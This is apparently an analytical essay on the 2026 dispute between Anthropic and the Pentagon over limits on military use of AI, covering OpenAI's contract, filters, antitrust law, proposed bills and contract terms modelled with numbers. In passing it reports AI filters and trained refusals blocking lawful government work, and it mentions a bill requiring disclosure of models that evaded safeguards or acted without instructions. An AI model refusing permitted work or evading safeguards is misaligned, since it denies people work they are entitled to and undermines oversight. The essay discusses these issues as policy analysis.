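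The best evidence against a general retreat from military work is that Anthropic's rivals signed agreements with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its agreement shortly after the designation, and Google later agreed to classified work, so the Pentagon still had willing suppliers, at least among the largest developers. Toh and Mullins think the new deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

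Quick signatures don't prove that these companies trust the government. They had a chance to take business from a leading competitor, and may have thought their own terms were unlikely to provoke a similar dispute. A wary supplier can also sign and then invest less in adapting its model, which outsiders would struggle to detect. Comparing the number of bidders, their prices and their terms before and after February 2026 would provide better evidence. However, the effect of the designation would still be hard to separate from the effect of rapid changes in the models.

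The government may have wanted a reputation for being tough. Duffy cites a senior defense official who told Axios, before the deadline, that the department would "make sure they pay a price". In the numerical example, the military loses 55 if it loses the developer after integration, and gains 5 if a later developer gives up its limit. Ignoring discounting, punishing one company would therefore make up for the loss if it led to concessions on at least 11 later contracts. With a fallback of 80, the military would lose only 5, and a single concession would make up for it. The rivals' willingness to sign could be evidence that the punishment worked, but they might have accepted the same terms without it.

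### Limits that developers hold jointly

If every capable developer barred the contested use, the military would accept the limit, because a contract with the limit is worth 45 to it and its fallback is worth 30. Developers that would each lose 200 from the use don't need an agreement to bar it, because they would lose money at any price low enough for the military to prefer a contract that allows it. An agreement matters when developers would lose less from the use.

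Suppose four developers with equal models adopt the same limit, charge 15 and are equally likely to win each contract. Each expects a profit of 5/4, or 1.25, per contract. A developer that would lose only 20 from the contested use could offer unrestricted use for just under 20. The military would prefer this offer, and the developer would expect to net almost 8. If the others would also lose only 20, they could respond by dropping their limits and competing until nobody made a profit. Fear of this response would stop all four from dropping the limit if their discount factors were at least 0.84.

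Developers that would lose 200 cannot credibly make that threat. They can cut their price to 10 and keep the limit, but the company that abandoned it can still sell unrestricted use at 15 and net 3 on every contract. That is more than the 1.25 it expected from cooperating, so even a patient company would do better by abandoning the common limit. Pressure from outside the market might still keep companies to the limit. A company would lose more by abandoning it if skilled staff at every company refused to work on the same uses, or if civilian customers left any developer that allowed them.

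The agreement among the four also depends on the price staying at 15. If they shared a limit but competed on price, the price would fall to 10 and none would have a profit to protect. A joint limit is therefore easiest to maintain among companies that also avoid competing on price, which is one of the main practices antitrust law is meant to prevent.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the District of Columbia paid them more, even though their customer was a government and they believed their cause was good. AI developers could argue that they were seeking a safety limit, not more money. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978)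 makes that defense difficult. The engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court held that they could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

Neither case involved limits on how a customer uses a product, so the outcome for AI developers is uncertain. A court might treat their agreement like an industry safety standard and weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. The Defense Production Act can protect some agreements that serve national defense from antitrust claims, but only if the government approves them, and here the government is the customer the limits would restrict.

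Joint limits would also undermine Anthropic's best answer to the objection that companies should not overrule elected governments, because that answer depends on the Pentagon being free to buy from someone else. If all the leading developers refused the same uses, a few executives would in effect decide what the military could do with AI.

Developers can lawfully adopt the same limits if each decides independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have done with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Antitrust law also generally permits them to lobby together for a law. Duffy argues that Congress should set the legal boundaries for such uses. A statute would also bind every developer, including the one that objects least, so the others would no longer lose contracts by refusing.

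## Who decides what the limits mean

In February 2026, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News. If that was true, Anthropic's bans on these two uses would have restricted almost nothing the department wanted to do, yet the department refused to agree to them. A senior Pentagon official argued that the military was responsible for using Anthropic's tools legally, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On this view, a ban is objectionable even if the military never wants the banned use, because it gives a company a say in what the ban covers.

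Most of the power in a refusal right lies in who interprets the limit, who can see a breach, and what happens after one. In the numerical example, suppose the price is 15 and the contract bars the contested use but lets the military judge whether a request falls under the ban. If m is the chance that the military decides in its own favor, the developer expects to net

5 − 0.1 × 200 × m = 5 − 20m,

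which reaches zero when m is 25 percent. A developer that expects to lose the argument more than one time in four should not sign at that price.

The military can also gain 50 by knowingly breaking a ban. If the developer finds out and ends the service, the military loses 70, so it has a reason to comply only if the chance of discovery is above 50/70, or about 71 percent. If it has a rival developer's model ready, it loses only 15, and even certain discovery would not deter it.

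### Anthropic's proposed bans

In the fall of 2025, the department wanted a clause that would let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's account of the facts quotes no other wording from the drafts that Amodei and Michael exchanged between December and March, but their emails show where they disagreed.

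Michael called Anthropic's limits "just not workable" and wrote that the military sees no distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces Amodei's February 15 reply, which said that some of Anthropic's intent might have been lost in the exchange of legal language. Shortly before the deadline, Amodei objected that US law does permit domestic surveillance and that the department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Anthropic said publicly that the latest draft had made "virtually no progress", according to PBS News' *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says* (2026). The court does not quote the version Michael sent on March 4, when he thought a deal was close, so its account doesn't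 show which side had changed its position.

A flat ban lets a developer compare a use with the contract's wording without first settling what surveillance law allows. That wording still needs interpreting. Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work and opposed mass domestic surveillance, but a database of calls between Americans and people abroad could count as either. The military and Anthropic could disagree about whether the ban covers such a database, and a court might side with the military.

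Anthropic would also have struggled to learn of a breach, because it cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. That strike may not have broken either ban, but a developer that cannot find out whether its model was used in such a widely reported strike has little chance of detecting secret surveillance.

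Michael also objected to having to call Anthropic for exceptions. In a podcast interview that CDR Salamander (2026) transcribes in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, he gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that the military would have two minutes to shoot down, and said the company later denied telling him to call. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Anthropic said "every iteration" of its proposed language allowed missile defense. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Michael was complaining about the older contract, which he said barred the use of AI against missile attacks. If Anthropic's drafts did allow missile defense, a commander facing a missile would not have needed to call.

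### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI accepted the standard Anthropic refused. Altman called Michael on February 25, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and they had a rough framework within a day, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. The passages OpenAI has published allow the department to use its models "for all lawful purposes", then define most of the limits by reference to existing law and policy.

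Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause is only as strict as the rules it refers to. The main one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote and can change. It calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

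OpenAI says later changes to the laws and policies would not matter, because the contract refers to them "as they exist today". The published passages give a date that might lock in the current version only for the weapons directive. They cite some statutes with the year Congress passed them, but that year does not tie the contract to the statutes' current wording. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman concludes that the public cannot assess OpenAI's claim without the full agreement.

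OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which its cloud-only agreement rules out. Anthropic had considered the same arrangement and judged it inadequate. OpenAI's argument holds for a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its connection, but not for a connected system in which a model on a remote server picks the targets.

The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the laws and directives it listed. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that this left questions about "novel ways that AI could potentially enable legal surveillance", TechRadar reported. OpenAI and the department amended the agreement on March 2, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Under the new clause, "consistent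 with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. The clause also states that the department understands this to cover deliberate tracking, including with personal data it has bought.

Tillipman sees two ways to read "consistent with applicable laws". The phrase could reinforce a separate ban, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. She favors the second reading, because the rest of the agreement also relies on legal authorities that the government interprets.

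The sentence about purchased data supports the broader reading. The government can often buy such data legally, so the sentence would add little if the clause barred only illegal surveillance, and courts generally prefer a reading that gives every part of a contract some effect. OpenAI therefore has a good argument that it won a limit stricter than the law. But the military applies the clause first, while planning the work, and a court might not consider the question until years later.

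The word "intentionally" could also exempt surveillance that is a by-product of other work. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts, and the answer includes detailed profiles of forty Americans. The analyst did not set out to watch them, so the department could say the clause does not apply. Tillipman warns that the word could leave little of the ban unless the contract defines surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or sets rules for handling them. Anthropic had raised a similar danger in its own negotiations, telling the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

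Without that word, though, the military could breach the contract whenever an American's name turned up in legitimate foreign intelligence. A better solution is for the contract to set rules for handling such results. For example, it could require analysts to hide the names and record who later asks to see them.

The amendment also leaves "domestic surveillance" undefined. Tech Policy Press asked what the contract counts as mass domestic surveillance, and which forms of it OpenAI thinks the law now permits. The department told OpenAI that it already considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, but if it defines the term narrowly, it can sincerely promise not to conduct such surveillance and still assemble profiles that OpenAI would object to.

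OpenAI says the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its models. According to a post by Brown described in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's head of national security partnerships went further, saying the contract excludes intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that covers most of what the CIA and NSA do. Fortune adds that legal scholars have questioned the distinction between this work and military activities under Title 10. But the agreement contains a paragraph on intelligence activities, so it presumably covers some intelligence work elsewhere in the department, such as at a combatant command.

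OpenAI is much better placed than Anthropic to notice a breach. Its filters check requests, and its contract provides for company engineers to work with the combatant commands. These engineers might see a forbidden use that a filter misses, although secrecy rules could prevent them from describing it to executives who lack clearance.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. Tillipman points out that termination comes after the forbidden use and withdraws the technology entirely. Under a standard procurement contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later under the Contract Disputes Act. That law does not apply to Other Transaction agreements. Even a clear right to terminate may not work in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude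 if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

### When a filter blocks a lawful use

OpenAI's filters could make up for weak contract wording. In the numerical example, suppose the military always interprets the limit in its own favor, but a filter has a chance s of stopping the contested use. The developer then expects to net

5 − 20(1 − s),

which is positive if s is above 75 percent. A developer that hands over a fixed copy with no filter has an s of zero and expects to lose 15. Two developers with the same objections could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions about the same contract language.

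Amodei doubted that the filters would work well. In an internal memo that leaked in March, he called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to the court. He was writing about a rival that had just won the business his company lost, but filters do have a serious weakness. The request and data that a filter checks may not show whether a list of phone numbers belongs to Americans or whether the analyst has a warrant.

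Filters also hurt the military when they wrongly block ordinary work. If a filter blocks a share f of that work, the military's net payoff is 45 − 100f. At 5 percent, the mistakes reduce its payoff by as much as the ban itself does. At 15 percent, the military does no better than it would with its fallback.

The published terms do not settle which provision prevails if a filter blocks something lawful. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters, but that phrase comes from its description of the agreement, not from the contract language it quotes. OpenAI could argue that permission to use a system for all lawful purposes is not a promise that the system will carry out every lawful request. The Pentagon could reply that it did not pay for a model that refuses lawful work. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to choose models without usage policies that might limit lawful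 military uses, and Tillipman thinks this instruction can reasonably cover filters and trained refusals as well as contract terms.

The answer may be in the parts of the contract that the government redacted. Biddle reports that in the February 27 version, these include all of a section called "System Oversight" and the text of a section on testing and refining OpenAI's "Mission Models". In the disputed draft, the "Mission Models" section contained the request for minimal refusal rates, and the redactions hide what, if anything, replaced it.

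In practice, the company that runs the filter prevails at first, because the request stays blocked while it and the Pentagon argue. The Pentagon can respond later by giving the next contract to someone else. Altman seems to understand this. Tillipman quotes him telling employees that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

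Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a shutdown during an operation and looked like an agreement rather than a constraint. Looking like an agreement probably mattered more, because OpenAI's filters could still interrupt an operation.

### Google, xAI and the unpublished terms

The Pentagon pressed four leading developers to accept "all lawful purposes" as the standard for military use, even in weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). By late February, xAI had agreed to that standard and to some classified work, Fortune (2026) reported. In May, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill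 would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The eight included Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

The detailed terms of the Google and xAI agreements have not been published. The Google and xAI papers that Biddle obtained have no oversight section like OpenAI's. This is weak evidence that the companies lack such terms, because he was still waiting for the contracts that cover their classified work. Either company could have negotiated its own filters or agreed to remove them. The public has another reason to want these documents, because Michael held xAI stock, according to financial disclosures that The Next Web describes.

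| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's agreement | Google's and xAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Flat bans on two uses | Any lawful use, with limits tied to law and policy and a clause on domestic surveillance | Any lawful use; further limits unpublished |
| Who interprets them | Each side reads the bans for itself; a court could decide later | The department, although OpenAI decides what its filters block | Unpublished |
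| Who can see a breach | The military and the contractors that run its servers | The military, OpenAI's filters and its cleared staff | Unpublished |
| What happens then | Anthropic can complain, go to court or withhold the next model | A filter may block the use, and OpenAI can terminate | Unpublished |

### Rules against a supplier's own policies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a contract clause that would extend the "any lawful use" standard to civilian agencies. Tillipman reports that the draft would also forbid AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies". The clause was still a proposal when she described it on March 10. If GSA added it to its master agreements, it could set the terms for many agencies at once.

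The clause would largely settle the conflict over filters in the government's favor, because it applies to the refusal itself. The refusals at the CDC are a reasonable argument for the clause. But a filter often cannot distinguish lawful requests from unlawful ones, so a developer that must never block lawful work would have to let many doubtful requests through, including some from employees acting without authority.

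Much would depend on what "discretionary" means. A developer could argue that it refuses to let its model direct autonomous weapons because the model is unreliable, which is a technical judgment. That argument would be harder to make about a refusal to compile profiles of Americans, since the model might do that well.

The Pentagon's guidance of October 20 supplies contract templates for carrying out President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The order requires language models to be truthful and politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Compliance with the order is mandatory, but officials can adapt the templates to each purchase.

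These rules concern slanted answers, but they could also affect refusals. Hegseth attributed Anthropic's position to "Silicon Valley ideology", so an official might call a built-in refusal an ideological judgment. A developer that had told users about the refusal could reply that the order permits judgments users can readily see.

The templates also require suppliers to provide documents about their models. This could ease the fear of undisclosed guardrails, which Lawfare lists among the government's arguments against Anthropic. But the guidance says that suppliers further from the original developer will generally have less information. Claude Gov, the model that worried the department most, reached it through other companies, so its documents might have been the least complete.

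### The case for a statute and the case for contracts

Contracts matter so much here partly because few laws apply. Platformer observes that no federal statute addresses autonomous weapons and that no regulation sets standards for AI surveillance. Existing surveillance laws and the Constitution still apply, but lawmakers wrote most of those rules before a machine could read millions of records. A contract that permits "any lawful use" therefore allows almost anything in areas the law doesn't cover.

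Tillipman argues that questions this important need a statute. Legislators debate a statute in public, and it binds everyone until they change it. A contract applies only to the parties that sign it, and they can amend it privately. The OpenAI amendment, for example, changed the surveillance terms after a few days of public anger, and pressure from the Pentagon could reverse the change just as quickly.

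One argument for contracts is that developers know their models and can act quickly. A developer that discovers a new failure in its model can propose a limit for the next version within weeks, while Congress might take years. A contract can also be written for one model and one task, and the developer can drop a restriction when the model improves. A statute that banned an unreliable use in 2026 could still be in force long after the technology had become safer than the people it replaced.

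Michael compares AI to aircraft and says Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the military where it may fly. CDR Salamander supports him with an example from Afghanistan, where some allied governments did not let their troops leave the base. He recalls districts with 2,500 allied soldiers where planners could use only 100 of them for combat. An operation that relies on several AI models could have the same trouble if each developer bans different uses.

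The comparison with aircraft is a stronger argument against a surveillance ban than against a reliability limit. Manufacturers tell pilots how fast and how heavily loaded a plane can safely fly, and Amodei presents the ban on autonomous weapons as a similar kind of limit. The example from Afghanistan shows the value of one set of rules for every supplier. An "any lawful use" standard would provide this, but so would a statute that banned certain uses whichever model the military chose.

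A statute would still have to be interpreted. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a law about business records "relevant" to an investigation. A court that met in secret approved the executive branch's reading of that law. The public learned of the program in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it, and a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) that the law did not authorize it. A new law on military AI could fail in the same way unless inspectors or judges can see how the military uses the models.

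The disputed limit on mass surveillance probably belongs in a statute, because better models will not remove the objection to such surveillance. A contract is probably the better place for the other disputed limit, on autonomous weapons, since it can more easily keep up with changes in how reliably models direct weapons. People who think a machine should never decide to kill would want that limit in a statute too.

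### Bills before Congress

The obvious place for such rules is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. By mid-July 2026, the House and Senate had separate versions of the 2027 act, which they would have to reconcile before it could become law. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes both versions as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy and lists frameworks for supply-chain risk among the reforms lawmakers were advancing.

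Both versions would also make "government purpose rights" the default in certain contracts. These rights usually let the government use a supplier's technical data or software for any government purpose. Field discusses them alongside a plan to help the military repair its own equipment, and it is unclear whether they would override a ban on using an AI model for surveillance. The Senate version does not explain how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors, through which many AI models reach the military.

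In October, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the department who can access their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behavior. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

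The bill was still a proposal in early October, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027. It would address some of the department's worries about hidden behavior in models. But the reports would go only from the developer to the Pentagon, so a company in Anthropic's position would still not know how the military was using its model.

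## Contract terms that protect both sides

In the numerical example, the military loses more if the developer halts all service than if it refuses only the contested use, especially during an operation. A developer with a sincere objection needs only the power to refuse the use it objects to, so the contract can grant that power and forbid the developer to stop any other service.

Thayer argues that a supplier's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access to critical technology" creates an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. Contract terms can remove most of the danger from withholding and altering. Conditions on access would remain, but the military can plan for conditions it read before signing.

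### Keeping ordinary service running

A continuity guarantee raises the military's expected return from 38 to 45 because it removes the developer's power to halt undisputed work. The standard disputes clause in ordinary procurement contracts also keeps suppliers working during a dispute. But as Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, it requires them to comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, who works for the military. A developer under this clause might have to supply the contested use first and argue about it later. Other Transaction agreements don't have to include the clause, so the two sides can write a narrower one that keeps undisputed work going and leaves the disputed use switched off until a neutral party rules on it.

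Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, explain why such a default is valuable. Parties who cannot foresee every event can still shape later bargaining by agreeing in advance on what happens if talks fail and which side holds the bargaining power. If ordinary service continues by default and the contested use stays off, the developer cannot demand 35 to restore service, and the military cannot demand money for giving up the contested use.

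The guarantee takes away the developer's main way of punishing a breach. A military that secretly goes ahead with the contested use would otherwise risk losing service worth 70, but under the guarantee it keeps the service whatever it does. A developer that agrees to a guarantee should therefore insist on damages for breach in the same contract.

The developer must also keep serving a customer after a dispute. The Pentagon did not finish replacing Claude in the 180 days it allowed itself, so nine months or a year of continued service would be safer than six months. The contract should set a fee for this service, because a year of unpaid support could easily use up the developer's whole profit, which is 5 in the example.

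A notice period serves the same purpose when a developer plans to leave, as Google did with Project Maven. Giving notice is easy for a developer that is leaving for commercial reasons. It is harder for one that has come to object to the customer's conduct as a whole, because its staff must spend more months on work they want to stop. Notice can also apply to new limits. A developer would announce a ban on another use during the current contract, and the ban would take effect in the next one.

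Payment terms can support the continuity guarantee. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, study a contract that lets the seller decide whether to deliver and sets one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery. They prove that this contract can lead to efficient investment and trade, provided a court can verify whether the seller delivered. A court can easily establish whether a service was running, so the result suits a continuity guarantee better than a ban on mass surveillance.

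In the example, the military pays the full 15 in advance, so the developer loses no money by halting service. If the military instead pays 10 when the developer finishes adapting the model and the other 5 in installments while the service runs, a halt costs the developer whatever it has not yet collected. Paying all 15 in installments would make a halt more expensive still, but the state could then demand an end to the ban while it owed the developer everything. Once the developer has its 10, the state needs a penalty above 15 to make the developer give up the ban, compared with a penalty above 5 if the state has paid nothing.

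### A fixed version and the right to retrain it

Running a fixed copy on its own servers protects the military from remote changes, as long as the license lets it do so throughout the notice period and the transition. The developer can no longer remotely fix a fault it discovers later or tighten a safeguard that someone has bypassed, but it can still warn the military and offer a corrected version.

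Hegseth's memo of January 2026 makes it harder to rely on a fixed copy. Trope quotes its instruction that the department be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The memo makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. Thirty days leaves little time for testing, and every new version makes the military depend on the developer's cooperation again. The military can reduce this dependence by keeping the last accepted version usable until it has finished testing the next.

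The military also wants to change models itself. In August 2025 the Department of Defense published an AI supplement to its *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025). Trope counts nine references to retraining in the supplement's fifteen pages. The supplement also aims to avoid dependence on one supplier and to let AI systems move between platforms. The department has reason to settle these matters early. In 2006 GAO found that the Army and Air Force had to change their maintenance plans for several weapon systems, including the C-17 transport plane, because they lacked rights to the technical data. GAO advised securing such rights early in a purchase, when the department has the most leverage.

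A right to retrain could destroy a refusal right, because a military that can change a model's behavior can train away its refusals. The supplement says a model's weights and related data determine the ability to "modify the model's behavior". Trope notes that the supplement does not say who would do the retraining or control its purpose, and expects many developers not to bid if the department wants no limits on retraining. One compromise is for the developer to retrain the model at a price set in the contract. Another is to let the military retrain it for listed purposes, such as reading a new type of sensor data, while keeping the contract's bans on certain uses.

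### Model weights in escrow

A military that uses a model through the developer's cloud has no copy to fall back on. Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds the model's weights and the software needed to run them, and gives them to the military if a specified event occurs. Obvious release conditions are the developer's bankruptcy and a halt in service that breaks the continuity guarantee. An outsider has to be able to check quickly whether a condition has been met, so forty-eight hours without service would work as a condition, but "bad faith" would start another dispute.

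Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) compares such deposits to the hostages rulers once exchanged to make their promises believable. It distinguishes reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship from threats that one side makes to gain an advantage. Escrow is a safeguard of this kind, while Hegseth's ultimatum is a threat. Williamson also recognized that a hostage is safer if its holder has no use for it and so is less tempted to keep it. Model weights make poor hostages by this standard because the military would like to have them, so it should not be the one to decide whether a release condition has occurred.

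A set payment on release from escrow would also reduce the temptation. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1998), in *Sequential Investments and Options to Own*, analyze a venture that one party owns at first and the other can later buy at a set price. They find that this arrangement leads both parties to invest efficiently when one invests after the other, much as a developer adapts its model before a military integrates it. Escrow release is similar in that the military would pay an agreed price to take control, but the developer would keep its own copy and its other customers.

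For the developer, the main drawback of escrow is the risk of theft. Trope describes AI models as "crown jewel" technologies that companies often protect by denying all customers access. A thief needs only one copy, and the developer cannot take it back. Suppose a theft would cost the developer 5,000 in the example's units. If escrow raised the chance of theft by one in a thousand, the expected loss of 5 would wipe out the developer's profit. If the developer has a 2 percent chance of breaking its continuity guarantee in peacetime, escrow saves the military at most 0.02 × 70 = 1.4. Escrow would then benefit the two sides jointly only if it raised the chance of theft by less than about three in ten thousand.

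Escrow is therefore hard to justify for a fixed copy that already runs on a classified network, as Claude did, because the military needs only a license to keep using it. For a cloud service, a safer version would put an encrypted copy on a military server and leave the key with the escrow agent, so that a thief would have to steal both. This would protect less well against the state, which could try to force the agent to hand over the key. The license should also keep the barred uses barred after release, because the developer's cloud filters would no longer check the military's requests.

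### Priced options to extend

The Department of Defense's *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions* advises officials to consider a priced option when they are unsure what data or rights they will need. With a priced option, the military pays for the right to buy something later at a price set now. Such an option can also protect the military when a contract ends. By then it has already integrated the model, and an even split would again set the price at 35, so an option to renew at 15 saves it 20.

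The developer bears the risk that its costs, its other customers or its opinion of the military will change before the military uses the option. It can charge for this risk. It may also prefer several six-month options, which give the military time to replace the model without committing the developer for years.

The military's option should cover only how long the service lasts. In the contracts that *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* examines, the buyer also chooses which version of the product to take, and may threaten to choose a wasteful one to improve its bargaining position. A military that can choose any use could likewise threaten the contested use, which gains it 50 and costs the developer 200. The paper finds that a buyer option can still produce the best outcome under its preferred model of such threats. If the option excludes the barred uses, the contract does not have to rely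 on that model.

### A closed list and free waivers

The refusal right also needs protection, starting with a closed list of barred uses that both sides agree on before signing. Any lawful use not on the list is allowed. Each entry needs a definition, exceptions such as missile defense, and examples of both barred and allowed uses. By accepting the list, the military gives up an expected gain of 5.

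The developer gives up its right to object to a use it failed to foresee. At a price of 15, it can accept up to a 2.5 percent chance that an unlisted use will cost it 200. If the chance is higher, the developer should ask for a higher price or a shorter contract. Bowne found that AI firms prefer flexible agreements that they can revise as they learn. Two-year contracts with a new list each time would preserve some of that flexibility.

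A contractual limit can be useful even if it only repeats existing law. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology that a developer generally cannot sue to enforce other people's constitutional rights against unreasonable searches. If the contract prohibits the same searches, the developer can sue for breach of contract.

The easiest way for the state to avoid a closed list is to refuse to sign one. Under Hegseth's January memo, the Pentagon's negotiators must refuse unless he makes an exception.

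A rule against payment for waivers makes the list more believable. The developer can still permit a barred use, but only for free, so it cannot profit by listing uses it does not object to, and the military cannot pay it to abandon its limits. With the example's original numbers, the rule leaves neither side worse off, because they could not have agreed on a price anyway. But if the use would cost the developer only 20, the rule blocks a trade that would leave the two sides better off by a combined 30.

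The rule is hard to enforce, because neither side will sue over a payment that both wanted. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) makes the general point that a contract does not affect later bargaining if neither party would go to court over it. The two sides could also disguise the payment as a generous price on the next contract. An outside auditor would have to look for such payments, and the contract could require the developer to give up any the auditor found.

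### Damages set in advance

Edlin and Reichelstein compare two remedies for a broken contract. Under expectation damages, either side may break the contract if it pays the other side what that side would have gained from performance. Under specific performance, a court orders the side that broke the contract to carry it out. In their model, the two sides sign a fixed-price contract, invest, and can renegotiate once they learn how much they want to trade.

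If the parties want more than the contract promised, the side that invested has to share the extra gain, so it may invest too little. Edlin and Reichelstein call this a holdup tax. If the parties want less than the contract promised, the investor can still claim the return it would have earned on the full amount, so it may invest too much. The parties can choose a promised quantity that makes these effects cancel out. Either specific performance or damages can then give one investing side the right incentive. When both sides invest, specific performance can still work under certain conditions, but damages generally cannot. Damages protect only the victim of a breach, so the two sides would need different promised quantities, and the contract can contain only one.

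*Cadillac Contracts and Up-Front Payments* finds that damages suit cases in which only one side invests, but in many ways, if the contract promises a very high quality or quantity and the parties make up-front payments. It also finds that specific performance suits cases in which both sides invest, but each in only one way. A developer and a military each invest in many ways, so neither result fits them exactly.

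The developer also has reason to prefer a court order to damages because the court needs less information to issue one. Edlin and Reichelstein point out that a court awarding damages has to estimate the victim's loss, while a court ordering performance only has to check whether the parties delivered and paid. But the developer generally can't get such an order under US law. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the government, awards money and usually cannot order the military to stop a use. The developer therefore needs the contract to specify the sum owed for a breach.

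If the military would owe 200 in damages for a secret use worth 50, it has reason to comply when the chance of discovery is at least 25 percent, because the expected damages are then at least as large as the gain. If the only punishment is losing the service, the chance of discovery has to be above 71 percent. Damages therefore deter a breach more effectively than a cutoff does, and they don't endanger ordinary operations.

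If the chance of discovery is only 10 percent, the damages set in the contract have to be 500, and a court might refuse to enforce them. American courts accept damages set in advance if they are a reasonable forecast of a loss that is hard to prove, but not if they are a penalty. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the government tried to collect a set sum from a dried-egg supplier that had missed an inspection deadline but was ready when the government asked for shipment. The Supreme Court called the sum a penalty and would not enforce it. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, by Edlin and Hermalin, describes a similar obstacle in theory. When the parties have only imprecise information about what happened, the best contract may require terms that courts consider punitive.

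A better way to strengthen the deterrent is to make discovery more likely. The military's servers could log requests in a record that staff cannot alter and only a neutral reviewer can read. If this raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, damages of 100 would be enough, and a court could hardly call that excessive for a loss of 200.

Damages may also influence a state less than a company. A special Treasury fund pays most court judgments against the US government. The Contract Disputes Act requires the agency to repay the fund, but it does not cover Other Transaction agreements, so the command that broke such an agreement might never pay for the breach. The Antideficiency Act prevents officials from promising money that Congress has not provided, so the department might have to set aside money for damages when it signs.

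### Protection against retaliation

A developer could ask the military to promise not to punish a refusal by any means outside the contract. A developer in Anthropic's position needs this term more than any other, but it is also the term US law is least likely to enforce, because a contracting official generally cannot give away powers that Congress granted to the defense secretary.

The contract can still make a designation harder to justify. To use 41 U.S.C. § 4713, the secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. If the contract already provides a fixed copy, testing rights and a paid transition, the developer can point to these as less intrusive measures. This would help only if a court examined the finding closely. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion even though the company had offered a smooth transition.

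A promise of compensation is more likely to hold up than a promise not to act, as the *Winstar* case showed. A contract could require the military to pay a set sum if it designates the developer because of a refusal. In the example, a payment of 20 would offset a penalty of 20 and remove the pressure to give in. But real penalties can cost a developer far more than the contract is worth, as Anthropic feared in 2026, and no official is likely to promise billions of dollars. Only Congress could fully protect a developer, by limiting the powers used to impose these penalties.

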